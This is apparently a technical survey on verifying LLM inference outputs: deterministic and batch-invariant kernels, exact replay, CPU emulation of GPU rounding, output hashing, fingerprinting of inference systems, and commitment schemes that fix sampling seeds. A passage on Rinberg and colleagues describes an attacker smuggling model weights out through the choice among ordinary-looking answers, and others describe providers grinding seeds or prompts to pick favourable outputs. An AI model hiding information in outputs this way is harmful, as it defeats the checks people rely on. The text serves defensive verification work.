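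The Chinese developer DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels for training and inference. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes their overhead as "minimal". DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS with its own library throughout and dropped split-K in most cases, then optimised its kernels until they matched or beat standard split-K in most major scenarios.

For attention, DeepSeek gives each sequence to a single core where it can, to avoid splits. This is inefficient when the sequences don't divide evenly among the cores. With 140 sequences on 132 cores, for example, 8 sequences would need a second round that left 124 cores idle. DeepSeek therefore wrote another kernel that spreads each leftover sequence over several cores but adds the numbers in the same order, so a sequence gets the same bits from either kernel. This suggests that much of the slowdown elsewhere comes from general-purpose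 kernels that nobody has tuned for a particular model, although few providers could afford to write their own.

### When the number of GPUs changes

Large models are usually spread over several GPUs. Under tensor parallelism, the most common method within one machine, each GPU holds part of every large weight matrix. In some layers, each GPU computes complete sums for its own share of the outputs, so the number of GPUs doesn't affect how each sum is divided. In others, each GPU computes only part of every sum, and the GPUs then add their partial totals. Two GPUs would divide a sum of 4,096 products into two parts of 2,048, while four would divide it into four parts of 1,024. Batch-invariant kernels on each GPU can't remove this difference.

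Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, solve the problem by adding numbers in a fixed tree. Suppose a sum has eight pieces. The kernel adds pieces 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8, then adds neighbouring results in pairs until one total remains. With two GPUs, each computes half of the tree and they add their two totals at the end. With four, each adds one of the first pairs and the GPUs combine their results in the order the tree sets, so the additions are the same as with two.

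Zhang and colleagues tested this on problems from AIME 2024 with fixed seeds, using 12 combinations of GPU count (1, 2, 4 or 8) and batch size. With standard kernels, Qwen3-8B gave 12 different answers to every problem. Batch-invariant kernels reduced the average to 7.87 different answers per problem, and adding the tree reduced it to 1.

Batch-invariant kernels without the tree gave consistent results across batch sizes only on one or two GPUs. Combining partial totals from two GPUs takes one addition, and a + b equals b + a even after rounding. With more GPUs, the order in which the totals are added can change the result. vLLM's mode now fixes that order, so batch size should no longer affect results for a given number of GPUs, provided the size of the data they exchange is a multiple of 16 bytes, as it is for all the models on its tested list. Agreement between different numbers of GPUs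 still requires something like the tree, which slows responses. In tests on four GPUs, the tree and the batch-invariant kernels together added 22 to 63% to the response time. Without the tree, a specification has to state how many GPUs the provider used.

### Keeping the fast kernels

Zhao and colleagues argue that determinism doesn't require full batch invariance. Most standard kernels are already position-invariant, meaning a request gets the same bits in any slot of a batch as long as the batch's shape stays the same. Their system, CoRun, therefore keeps the shape constant. It processes each prompt alone, then generates text in batches of exactly 256 slots, filling any empty ones with dummy tokens. It also turns off split attention during generation and combines results across GPUs in a fixed order, because the standard versions of these two operations are not position-invariant.

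CoRun processed 15 to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. It works best when the server is busy; with a single active request, padding to more than 64 slots made it slower than the batch-invariant kernels. Zhao and colleagues found that 32 prompts on each of three models gave the same results alone and in a batch. The answers were at most 8 tokens long, too short to show many flipped tokens, but the test also checked that each token's probability matched exactly, which would have revealed most smaller differences.

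LLM-42 allows inconsistent results at first and then corrects them. The server generates a few dozen tokens with its normal kernels, then checks them by running them through the model again in one parallel pass of fixed shape. It keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the one from the checking pass, and resumes from there. The checking pass also overwrites the cached keys and values, because rounding differences in the cache could otherwise affect later tokens. LLM-42 checks only the requests that need determinism. In the 11-request example, it generated 911 tokens a second instead of 415.

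Longer windows lead to more recomputation, because the server must discard every token after a mismatch. The server had to recompute 6.8% of tokens with 32-token windows and 46% with 256-token windows. LLM-42 therefore checks short windows from several requests together. When every request was deterministic, it recomputed between 0 and 11% of tokens, depending on the workload. Every token the customer receives agrees with a pass of fixed shape, so an outside verifier with the same hardware should be able to repeat only those passes and ignore the original batches.

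Detent, a system built by Xin and colleagues, relies on the observation that many fast kernels are batch-invariant once the software has chosen their settings. The batch affects the results of these kernels by influencing which settings the software chooses. For instance, the number of splits in an attention kernel may depend on how many requests are waiting. Detent analyses the code that chooses the settings, finds the smallest set of values that would stop the batch from affecting the results, and fixes those values before the server starts. Fixing six values was enough for Llama 3.1 70B, and fixing nine was enough for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

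When tuned to the expected traffic, Detent took 4% to 17% longer per token than the standard engines. On Llama 3.1 8B, it also had a lower median response time than LLM-42, even when Detent made every request deterministic and LLM-42 made only 2% of them deterministic. But for long documents processed in bulk, LLM-42 was up to 2.6% faster if no more than a fifth of requests were deterministic.

However, the fixed values have to suit the traffic. With values tuned for short chats, Qwen3-30B-A3B took up to 4.17 times as long on long documents. A provider whose traffic changes will want to retune the values, and new values can change the text of an answer. A verifier therefore needs to know which values the server used to produce that answer.

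### Do these modes really give identical bits?

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang on an H200 GPU. They computed the logits for the same text in two ways and counted how often every bit matched. They varied the other requests in the batch, how the server split the prompt into chunks, and whether it reused part of the cache. They also compared logits from token-by-token generation with logits from prefill. FA3 and Triton are alternative attention kernels.

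| Mode and attention kernel | Model | Batch | Chunks | Generation against prefill | Cache reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FA3 | Llama 3.1 8B | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| vLLM, Triton | Llama 3.1 8B | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| SGLang, FA3 | Llama 3.1 8B | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| SGLang, Triton | Llama 3.1 8B | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
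| vLLM, FA3 | Gemma 3 4B | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| vLLM, Triton | Gemma 3 4B | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang, FA3 | Gemma 3 4B | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| SGLang, Triton | Gemma 3 4B | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |

The comparison with prefill matters most for replay, because a verifier would prefer to check a text with prefill. For Llama, three of the four setups allow an exact check at prefill speed. With SGLang's Triton kernel, an honest provider's logits would fail 381 of 384 comparisons, and the verifier would have to generate the text again, using the full compute of generation. Gemma 3 failed in every category, although vLLM has never listed it as a tested model.

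A request's output can change even when its logits are identical if the sampler behaves differently from batch to batch. SGLang's deterministic mode, like vLLM, computes Gumbel noise from each request's own seed. But Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's seeded outputs changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used temperature zero or top-p. Detent accepts only seeded temperature sampling. In each of three test setups, all 512 of its sampled answers stayed the same in other batches and matched when the system scored the finished text again.

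Qin and colleagues' own engine, Vosti, has a machine-checked proof that the logits depend only on the request's tokens, however the server schedules its work and manages its cache. The proof also shows that each kernel performs the same operations in the same order for a request in any batch. It assumes that the compiler translates the kernels correctly. Vosti guarantees repeatability but not correctness, since an engine that made the same mistake every time would still be repeatable. In tests on seven Llama and Gemma models, Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons. It generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode.

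New kernels can easily break batch invariance and still pass ordinary tests, which allow small numerical differences. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, examined 83 published kernels that AI agents had written for batched work and found violations in 19. One of the 19 calculated its number of attention splits from the batch size. Bao and colleagues then had the agents' software reject any kernel whose code let the batch size influence such a setting, or whose output changed when the same input was put in a larger batch. The share of batch-invariant kernels rose from 67.6% to 91.9%, and the kernels kept most of their speed.

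### What exact replay gives a verifier

If the provider and verifier run the same batch-invariant system on matching hardware, the verifier can test whether the two results are equal, and a single mismatched token proves that something departed from the specification. With ordinary kernels, rounding also causes mismatches, so those caused by a slightly degraded model can be mistaken for rounding differences.

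Suppose a degraded model picks the same token as the genuine one 98% of the time. If the tokens are independent, a 500-token answer contains at least one mismatch with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or 99.996%. A change that affected only one token in 1,000 would still go unnoticed in 61% of such answers. Comparing logits as well would almost certainly expose it at once, because even a small change to the weights alters the last bits of the logits.

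A batch-invariant kernel reliably gives the same bits only on the same type of GPU. Cankaya explains that the chip's design fixes the order of addition inside a tensor-core instruction. An A100 adds eight products at a time to a running total, and other generations use other arrangements. Software can choose the sequence of instructions but can't change what happens inside one, so the same kernel may give different bits on an A100 and an H100. In Cankaya's tests, different cards of the same type gave identical results, even when rented from different cloud companies, so a verifier doesn't need access to the provider's own machines.

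To check an old answer, a verifier also needs the software version that produced it. Cankaya found that major updates to the kernel libraries changed the model's internal values by 1 to 5%, while a minor update had no effect.

The provider also has to agree to run these kernels. In vLLM, whoever starts the server switches the mode on, and a customer cannot request it. Developers who train their own models have a reason to want it. In reinforcement learning, one program typically generates answers and another recalculates their probabilities to update the model, and training can fail if the two round differently. In a test by Xin and colleagues on a small reasoning model, the average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 with standard kernels, while with Detent it reached 0.843. DeepSeek also cites consistency between training and inference as a reason for its kernels. A company that only serves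 other developers' open-weight models gains much less and still loses speed. If it keeps its ordinary kernels, a verifier who wants exact replay needs a record of each batch's size.

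## Reproducing every bit from a record of how the run was done

A provider who keeps the ordinary kernels can still make its outputs repeatable by recording everything that determined the order of addition. The verifier then recreates those conditions. Cankaya lists five facts that the provider has to record:

1. the GPU model, which fixes the arithmetic inside each tensor-core instruction;
2. the exact weights, in the number format the server used;
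3. how the server spread the model over several GPUs, separately for prefill and for generation;
4. the software versions, including any custom kernels;
5. the batch size at each forward pass.

The first four rarely change while a server is running. The batch size changes constantly as requests arrive and finish, but recording it takes only one whole number per pass, or about 500 numbers for a 500-token answer. Servers that process new prompts and the next tokens of older requests in the same pass also have to record which requests were at which stage and how long each text was. The list covers only the computation of the logits, so the record also needs the seed, temperature and other sampling settings.

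NVIDIA's reproducibility guarantee for cuBLAS depends on some of the same facts. In a passage of the manual quoted in the forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*, NVIDIA guarantees the same bits on every run if the GPUs have the same architecture and number of cores. It does not guarantee this across software versions.

### Testing unmodified software

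Cankaya ran ordinary vLLM and HuggingFace's Transformers library on rented GPUs without turning on any deterministic mode. The prompts were typically 10,000 tokens long. In the generation tests, every run received the same tokens, so any difference had to come from the arithmetic. When the hardware, software, number format, division among GPUs and batch size were the same, repeated runs gave identical bits for nearly every model, including mixture-of-experts models with about 120,000 tokens of context.

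The exceptions were models with integer weights. Many providers store weights as 4-bit or 8-bit integers to save memory, and a kernel has to convert them back as it multiplies. Qwen3-8B gave identical results on every run when its weights had been converted with a method called AWQ. With another method, GPTQ, the results were identical only when vLLM used a kernel called Marlin. When Cankaya switched Marlin off, vLLM fell back on the ExLlama kernel, and repeated runs diverged because of atomic adds in ExLlama's code. Kimi K2 Thinking also gave varying results, which Cankaya traced to the conversion of its 4-bit weights.

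The provider has to replace such kernels, because it doesn't know the order in which their threads finished and so can't record it. Cankaya considers these kernels rare in modern inference software, but the cuDNN attention kernel that BlockLock detected was a default. A provider should therefore rerun some of its own requests before it promises exact replay.

Some details of a run did not affect the result. Placing successive layers on one, two or four A100s gave the same bits, since the GPUs only pass finished results to one another. The number of other requests in a batch could change the result, but their text never did. A verifier can therefore fill a batch with dummy text without seeing what other customers wrote, unless the server uses one scale factor for the whole batch, as some FP8 systems do. In prefill, the number of requests also stopped mattering above about 4,000 tokens. During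 generation, neighbouring batch sizes such as 4 and 5 sometimes gave the same bits, but this became rarer as the text grew longer.

With ordinary kernels, prefill and generation also round differently. To check a generated answer exactly, a verifier has to generate it again token by token, in batches of the recorded sizes, which is slower than using prefill. Replaying one request from a batch of 64 also means processing 63 dummy requests, unless the provider recorded the whole batch and the verifier checks all of it.

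### Imitating a GPU on a CPU

A verifier without the right GPU can imitate its rounding in software. Cankaya wrote an emulator that does this entirely on a CPU.

An A100's tensor core takes eight products and the running total, and lines up their digits with those of the largest. It cuts off all digits outside a 26-bit window, adds what is left as whole numbers, and cuts the result to FP32. Then it does the same with the next eight products. An H100's tensor core takes 16 products at once, which can change the answer. Suppose the first eight products include 1,048,576 and −1,048,576, the last eight include 0.01, and the rest are zero. On the A100, the two large numbers cancel in the first step, and the second step gives 0.01. The H100 lines up all 16 products with 1,048,576. The last digit it keeps is then worth about 0.03, so it cuts off the 0.01 and gives 0.

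NVIDIA doesn't publish these details. Cankaya took them from papers, including *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025), that had worked them out by feeding chosen numbers to the chips. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs. The paper's CPU simulator then matched the hardware in every bit on 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices.

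The emulator must handle exponentials, reciprocals and square roots differently, because GPUs approximate them with special circuits. The results can be off by up to two units in the last digit. Cankaya ran the exponential circuit on every possible 32-bit input and saved the results in a 4-gigabyte table for the emulator to look up.

The emulator also has to match the software. It adds blocks of products in the same order as the kernel, since the size of the running total determines which digits the tensor core cuts off next. It rounds to BF16 wherever the GPU writes results to memory. In attention, it merges one multiplication and one addition into a single step, as the compiler does, which rounds once instead of twice.

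Finally, emulating the GPU requires knowing which kernel it used. cuBLAS chooses a kernel based on the shapes of the matrices, and Cankaya found no obvious pattern in its choices. Cankaya instead queried the library for the kernel it would use for each shape a model needs and saved the results in a catalogue, which takes up only megabytes for hundreds of thousands of shapes. The emulator assigns each kernel in the catalogue to one of four patterns of addition.

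Cankaya tested the emulator on Qwen3-4B, which has 36 blocks, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. The emulator's results for the feed-forward part matched those of the A100, H100, L40 and L40S bit for bit. For the attention part, they matched the A100's in all 71 million intermediate values of a 4,000-token text, and a complete pass through the model also matched on that GPU. The published result for the L40 holds for CUTLASS, an open NVIDIA library, but not for cuBLAS, which PyTorch normally uses. On the L40, the two libraries gave different results for 37.6% of the values in one layer even at 8,000 tokens. The tests covered passes over whole texts, but not the one-token steps of generation.

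Emulation is slow, and estimates of how slow differ widely. For a 6,000-token request to a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, Cankaya's figures imply about 12 minutes on a 192-core server processor if emulation takes ten times as long as ordinary arithmetic, which Cankaya treats as a minimum. Badash and colleagues' unoptimised simulator took about 50 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. At that rate, the same request would take five days. Renting the right GPU will be cheaper for most verifiers. The emulator is more useful to a verifier who can't get that GPU or doesn't trust it.

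### Closed kernels, other chips and mixtures of experts

The emulator failed in one case on the H100. For a 100-token text, 37.9% of its values in one layer differed from cuBLAS's, because cuBLAS had used a kernel from NVIDIA's closed nvjet family. There were no differences at 250 tokens.

Since then, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, have worked out cuBLAS's order of addition without seeing its code. In one experiment, they gave it a sum of 576 terms, all zero except for a tiny number at the start and, further along, a large number followed by its negative. If the kernel adds all three into the same running total, the tiny number is lost to rounding when the large one is added, and the result is zero. If it adds the large pair in a separate part of the sum, the pair cancels there and the result is the tiny number. Yang and colleagues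 moved the pair along one position at a time. The result was first nonzero when the pair started at position 192, so the first part had 192 terms. The same scan revealed the next boundary and showed that the kernel had split the sum into three equal parts.

With such experiments, Yang and colleagues built their own kernels that match cuBLAS bit for bit on the H100 and two newer GPUs. On the GB300, they tested 110,813 random matrix shapes in 16-bit precision, and all but 60 matched. The 60 mismatches revealed a bug in cuBLAS, which sometimes leaves out the last few terms of a sum. In one case, adding up 8,648 ones gave 8,640. A verifier who wants identical bits must also copy such bugs. These results should help close the emulator's gap on the H100, but Yang and colleagues did not rebuild a whole model and covered attention only in theory.

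Cankaya's emulator covers only NVIDIA chips. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026) models the matrix units of three generations of AMD GPUs and checks the models against the hardware on 10 million random sets of inputs. The oldest of these GPUs, the MI100, adds two or four 16-bit products at a time without losing any digits and rounds once at the end, whereas NVIDIA's chips cut off digits along the way. Emulating a language model running on AMD hardware would still require modelling the special functions and the kernels.

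The emulator doesn't handle mixture-of-experts models either, although most leading models are of this type. Cankaya inspected the code of Qwen3's router and experts and found only operations that the emulator already includes. However, recording the batch size may not be enough for these models. The number of tokens an expert receives depends on the content of the other requests in the batch, so if a kernel chose its settings from that number, its rounding would depend on those requests too.

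### One hash for the whole computation

If a verifier can reproduce every bit, the provider doesn't have to store the model's internal values. For an 8,000-token text, the feed-forward part of a single block in Qwen3-4B produces about 350 million of these values, which take up 700 megabytes.

The provider can store a hash instead, a short code that changes completely if any bit of the data changes. Cankaya suggests hashing the hidden state of the last token at the last layer. A hidden state is the list of numbers the model uses to represent a token, and in Qwen3-4B it has 2,560 entries. A common type of hash reduces them to 32 bytes.

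The last token's final state can represent the whole computation because, at every layer, attention draws on the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which are computed from the layers below. A different weight, prompt or batch size will usually change some low-order bits, and these changes carry through to the final state. Rounding could still erase a single tiny change, but with a long text and many layers, most differences in the run affect many values.

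The hash leaves out the logits used to sample the earlier tokens. Those logits affect the last token's state only through the tokens the sampler picked. A matching hash therefore shows that the model processed this text under the recorded conditions, but the verifier still has to check each token against the seed.

Hashes also don't show how large a difference is. If the provider records a batch size of 17 instead of 16, output from the claimed model can fail the check just as output from a different model would.

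Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, describe a service built on exact comparison, in which operators lose a deposit if a rerun gives a different answer. In their main test, they ran 1,000 prompts on two separate H100 servers, for 10,000 runs in total. They hashed each run's prompt, logits and tokens together, and all the hashes matched. Changing the batch size by up to 20% made no difference, nor did running other jobs on the same GPUs. EigenAI uses its own kernels with a fixed order of addition, so these results aren't evidence about unmodified software. The kernels made responses only about 1.8% slower.

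During testing, faulty memory made some results vary until Alves and colleagues turned on error correction. A hardware fault can therefore make an honest provider fail an exact check, so a verifier should repeat a failed check before drawing conclusions.

None of the results from an A100 exactly matched those from an H100, although the logits differed by only about 0.0000001. According to Cooper and colleagues' formula for flipped tokens, a difference of that size would change a 500-token answer at temperature zero about once in 400,000 times. The two GPUs would almost always produce the same text but still fail the comparison, so EigenAI requires the verifier to use the same type of GPU as the operator.

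### Rounding as a signature

Each setup rounds differently, so Cankaya argues that rounding errors can serve as a signature of the hardware and software that produced an output. *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines* (2021) had already considered how an analyst could tell computing environments apart by a neural network's outputs.

Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, show that the text alone can be enough to identify the system that produced it. They tested 30 combinations of inference engine, attention software and GPU type. When they asked Qwen2.5-7B whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, the probability of "Yes" was 38% on one system, 50% on another and 56% on a third. They trained a classifier to recognise the system from its answers to thousands of prompts. At temperature zero, the classifier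 was always right, and 113 carefully chosen prompts were enough. At temperature 0.9, it identified the engine 76% of the time (guessing would give 25%), the GPU type 58% (33%) and the attention software 46% (17%).

The classifier could choose only among the systems in its training data, and a real service may run a different one. Wimbauer and colleagues consider the method infeasible for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because outsiders can't build copies of those companies' systems to train the classifier on.

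A verifier who has the log-probabilities or internal values can detect much more, if they use the same type of GPU as the provider. Cankaya reports in an earlier post, *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI* (2025), that a verifier with identical hardware can detect a wrong claim about the number of GPUs or the batch size during generation. On a different GPU type, most of these signs disappear. Cankaya measured how far the results moved when the verifier's settings differed from the provider's, and divided this by the difference caused by switching from an A100 to an H100 alone. A ratio near 1 means the verifier can't detect the wrong setting.

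| Setting that differed | Ratio in prefill | Ratio in generation |
|---|---|---|
| Method of converting weights to integers (AWQ or GPTQ) | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Attention software | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Batch size | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Number of GPUs sharing each layer | 0.90 | not measured |

The attention ratios average replays in both directions between the two GPU types. The others come from A100 results replayed on an H100.

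The signature also doesn't correspond exactly to product names. The H100 and H200 gave identical results. The A40 and A100 belong to the same generation, but the A40's results differed from the A100's almost as much as the H100's did.

The rounding shows the order of the additions but not which machine performed them. Cankaya's emulator, running on a CPU, produces the same bits as an H100. The signature is therefore weaker evidence of which hardware was used, but that doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether a text is an ordinary sample from the claimed model.

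Providers may be reluctant to hand over the record. Wimbauer and colleagues treat knowledge of a service's inference software as a security risk, and a log of batch sizes would show how busy the service is. The verifier also needs the exact weights, which developers of closed models keep secret. EigenAI lets verifiers rerun encrypted requests inside protected hardware, which hides the customer's text, but the verifier still has to run the model.

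Batch-invariant kernels shorten the record, because the provider no longer has to log batch sizes. They also remove any trace of batch size from the output. Cankaya sees this as a drawback for international agreements, where inspectors may want to know how much work a server did, and suggests that these agreements could require kernels that leave such a trace.

With ordinary kernels, a provider could run the same prompt and seed at several batch sizes and publish the text it liked best, and that text would still replay exactly from its record. Thinking Machines got 80 different answers about Feynman at temperature zero, which shows how much choice this could give a provider. Batch-invariant kernels help someone checking whether an output was selected, because they stop batch size from changing the text, but the provider can still choose the seed.

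## Fixing the random seed before the output is seen

A provider that is allowed to choose the seed can try different seeds until it gets an output it likes, and that output will still replay exactly. If a model solves a problem once in 1,024 draws on average, trying 1,024 seeds gives a 1 − (1 − 1/1024)¹⁰²⁴, or 63%, chance of at least one correct answer, and trying 5,000 gives a 99% chance.

Cryptographers call this kind of search grinding, and it is cheap with a language model. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens. At three dollars per million, 1,024 answers of 500 tokens cost about $1.50, and a million answers cost $1,500. The size of a search is often given in bits, with each extra bit doubling the number of tries, so 1,024 tries are a 10-bit search and a million are about a 20-bit search.

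Trying n seeds makes any particular answer at most n times as likely, because each draw has the original chance of producing it. If the model gives an answer once in a billion draws, a provider with 1,024 tries has about one chance in a million of getting it.

A search also shifts the overall distribution of answers. If the provider publishes the answer it likes most out of n draws, a common formula gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the published answers from the model's own distribution as ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. For 1,024 draws, that is 5.93 nats, or 8.6 bits. Roughly speaking, a typical published answer is then 380 times as likely to come from this procedure as from a single draw.

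Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula gives an upper limit on the divergence, not its exact value. Their counterexample is a model that outputs only 0 or 1, with equal probability. A provider can cause a divergence of at most 1 bit, by making its preferred output certain, but the formula keeps growing with n. For long texts the formula is nearly exact, because two draws almost never produce the same text. If no answer has a probability above one in a billion, the error for 1,024 draws is at most 0.002 nats. The divergence is smaller if the provider cares about only one property. For example, if an answer has the property with probability 1 in 1,024, a provider who stops at the first such answer, or gives up after 1,024 tries, shifts the distribution by 5.4 bits.

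Beirami and colleagues also showed that the best of n draws beats a fresh draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time. For 1,024 draws this limit is 99.9%, while an ordinary sample would win half the time. A reader who assumes the published answer is typical will therefore badly overrate the model.

### Commitments

To prevent such a search, the seed has to be fixed before anyone can see what it produces. *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) solved a similar problem. Alice and Bob have just divorced, live in different cities and want to flip a coin by telephone to decide who gets the car. If Bob calls heads and Alice then flips the coin, she can tell him that he lost however the coin landed.

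Blum's solution uses a one-way function f, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Alice picks a number x and sends Bob f(x). Bob guesses whether x is even or odd. Alice then sends him x, and he checks that f(x) matches the value she sent earlier. Bob wins if he guessed right.

The value f(x) is a commitment, a published value that binds its maker to a hidden one. A commitment needs two properties:

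- Hiding: nobody can learn anything useful about x from the published value. Otherwise Bob could work out whether x is even and always win.
- Binding: the maker cannot later reveal a different x that fits the published value. Otherwise Alice could wait for Bob's guess and then reveal a number that makes it wrong.

In Blum's full version, Alice squares her number and sends the remainder after division by n, the product of two 80-digit primes that Bob chose. Each such remainder has equal numbers of two kinds of square root, and Bob guesses which kind Alice started from. The remainder gives him no information about this, and Alice can't switch to the other kind unless she can factor n.

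Today the usual way to fix the seed in advance is to publish a cryptographic hash of a long random number. The number must be long because a customer could find a six-digit secret by hashing all one million possibilities.

### From a commitment to a seed

Blum intended the method for any situation in which one party must use a random number but would benefit from picking a particular one. Sampling from a language model fits this description. A provider and a customer could agree on a seed as follows:

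1. The provider picks a long random number s, keeps it secret and publishes its hash.
2. The customer sends the prompt and sampling settings. The provider gives the request the next free number, k, and records a hash of the request under that number.
3. The customer sends a fresh random number r.
4. The provider computes the seed as the hash of s, r and k together.
5. For each position i in the answer, the sampler computes its noise from a hash of the seed and i.
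6. The provider returns the answer and reveals s. The customer checks s against the commitment, recomputes the seed and replays the answer, or asks a verifier to do so.

The seed is unpredictable as long as either side picks its number at random. If the customer sent r before the provider had committed to s, the provider could try many values of s. A customer who had the model's weights and knew s before sending r could search for an r that leads to an embarrassing answer. Including k gives every request different noise, even if someone reuses a random number. The provider has to assign values of k in order, because choosing them freely would allow another search.

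Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, compute the noise from the seed and the position. A verifier can then compute the noise for every position at once, which suits prefill. They aim to stop an attacker who controls a server from smuggling out a model's weights in its answers. They require randomness that is tied to the request and that the attacker cannot choose, bias or search through retries, because a choice among ordinary-looking answers can itself carry information.

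Rinberg and colleagues also recommend using long seeds and including a secret random key in the hash, which is the role of s here. A 32-bit seed has only 4.3 billion possible values, so an attacker could work out in advance which ones are useful. In a stricter version, the hash also includes the prompt and all the tokens so far, so nobody can compute the noise for a later position until the earlier tokens exist. A verifier can still use prefill because the provider has already reported those tokens.

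Hashing commitments without any secret or outside number gives weaker protection. In *VeriLLM* (2025), a design for spreading inference over many computers, each participant publishes a commitment to its intermediate results, and a hash of all the commitments determines which results to audit. *VeriLLM* includes a lemma that no participant can predict this selection when committing. But the last participant to post can see all the other commitments, so it could compute the selection for several versions of its own results and post the version it prefers. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes the same problem for a provider working alone, which can fabricate a record, seal it, see which parts the verifier would check and start again. The customer's r prevents this because it arrives only after the provider has committed.

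### Who should supply the randomness

The six-step protocol protects the provider and the customer from each other, but they might work together or be the same company, so it doesn't protect a third party. A provider that publishes benchmark results usually sends the prompts itself, so it would know both s and r and could search as before.

**A seed chosen by the customer** is the simplest arrangement, and vLLM and SGLang's deterministic mode already support it. Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's API thousands of requests with fixed seeds, and the answers diverged at only a few positions. To replay an output, the customer must also know how the software turns the seed into noise. vLLM's code is public, but Karvonen and colleagues note that a provider with its own sampler would have to disclose the procedure or offer a standard one.

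Letting the customer choose the seed protects the customer but not the provider. A customer could try thousands of seeds on an open-weight model, find one that produces an offensive answer, request an answer from the provider with that seed, and publish it with a replay that reproduces it exactly.

An operator that merely reports a seed may have tried a thousand others first and kept the output it preferred. EigenAI, the service Alves and colleagues describe, reports a seed with each answer, but the customer has already put that seed into a signed request. The signature shows that the operator did not pick the seed after seeing the output, unless the operator and the customer are working together.

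**A public randomness beacon** publishes a random number at regular intervals, and nobody should be able to predict it. A provider who wants to publish a result can record the prompt and the rest of the specification, then compute the seed from the next number the beacon publishes. This protects readers even if the provider wrote the prompt, as long as the provider can't choose which of the beacon's numbers to use. A beacon that publishes once a minute produces 1,440 numbers a day, and taking the best of 1,440 draws can shift the output by 9 bits. The rule should therefore name the number in advance, for example the first one published after the provider records the prompt.

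Readers also have to trust the beacon. In *Verifiable Random Sampling*, Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues (2026) point out that beacons generally can't prove that their numbers are fresh if everyone who runs them is corrupt. They propose using a quantum computer instead. The latest block of a blockchain determines a set of random quantum circuits, and the computer's operator has to run them and post the results before a deadline. Faking good results on an ordinary computer would take too long. Anyone can check the results later, but checking takes a lot of computation, so a beacon run by several independent organisations is probably more practical for sampling seeds.

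A **verifiable random function**, or VRF, lets a provider compute a seed that others can check but not predict. *RFC 9381*, by Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues, defines it as the public-key version of a keyed hash. The provider holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. For each input, such as a request's number and prompt, the provider uses the secret key to compute the only correct output and a proof that anyone with the public key can check. The public key works like a commitment to the seeds of all future requests, so the provider doesn't need a new commitment for each one.

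The provider would normally generate its own key, which is not safe with every VRF. The RSA version in *RFC 9381* guarantees a single output per input only if the key was generated honestly, and Goldberg and colleagues forbid its use where that is in doubt. The elliptic-curve version gives this guarantee for any key.

The provider can also compute its VRF for any input, as often as it likes. Yeoh and colleagues warn that anyone working with the key holder can try many inputs and submit the one with the best output. A provider that writes the prompt or picks the request's number can therefore search over those instead of over seeds. Adding a beacon's number or the customer's r to the input prevents this, as long as the rest of the input is fixed first.

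| Source of the seed | Protects | Fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Provider alone | Nobody | The provider searches over seeds |
| Customer alone | Customer from provider | The customer searches over seeds or works with the provider |
| Provider's s and customer's r | Each from the other | The two work together |
| Provider's VRF | Each from the other | The provider can influence the input |
| Public beacon | Everyone, including third parties | The beacon is corrupt, or the provider can choose the number or change the prompt afterwards |

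### Keeping a log of every request

Even if nobody can choose the seed, the provider can still choose which outputs to show. To limit this, the provider can keep a numbered, append-only log. It should open an entry when a request arrives, before anyone knows the seed, and add a hash of the output when the run ends. If it opened entries only for finished runs, it could omit a run without leaving a gap in the numbers. In EigenAI, the operator posts its signed receipt only after running the request, so the receipts alone don't show how many runs it never posted.

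Rinberg and colleagues suggest storing such records in a Merkle tree. The software hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. Changing or deleting any old entry changes that final hash. To prove that an entry is among a million, the provider needs only about 20 hashes. Other parties have to keep copies of hashes they have seen and periodically check that the log still contains them, or the provider could quietly replace the whole tree.

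### Searching over prompts

If the person who writes the prompt already knows the seed, they can search over wordings instead of seeds. Adding "please" or an extra space shifts the logits and can change which token is sampled, so a thousand harmless rewordings can give many different answers to choose from. Including the prompt in the hash that produces the seed doesn't help, because each rewording then gets a new seed as well.

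The author therefore has to choose a prompt before the seed is known. The log can prove that they did if it contains a hash of the prompt, entered before the beacon published its number or the customer sent r.

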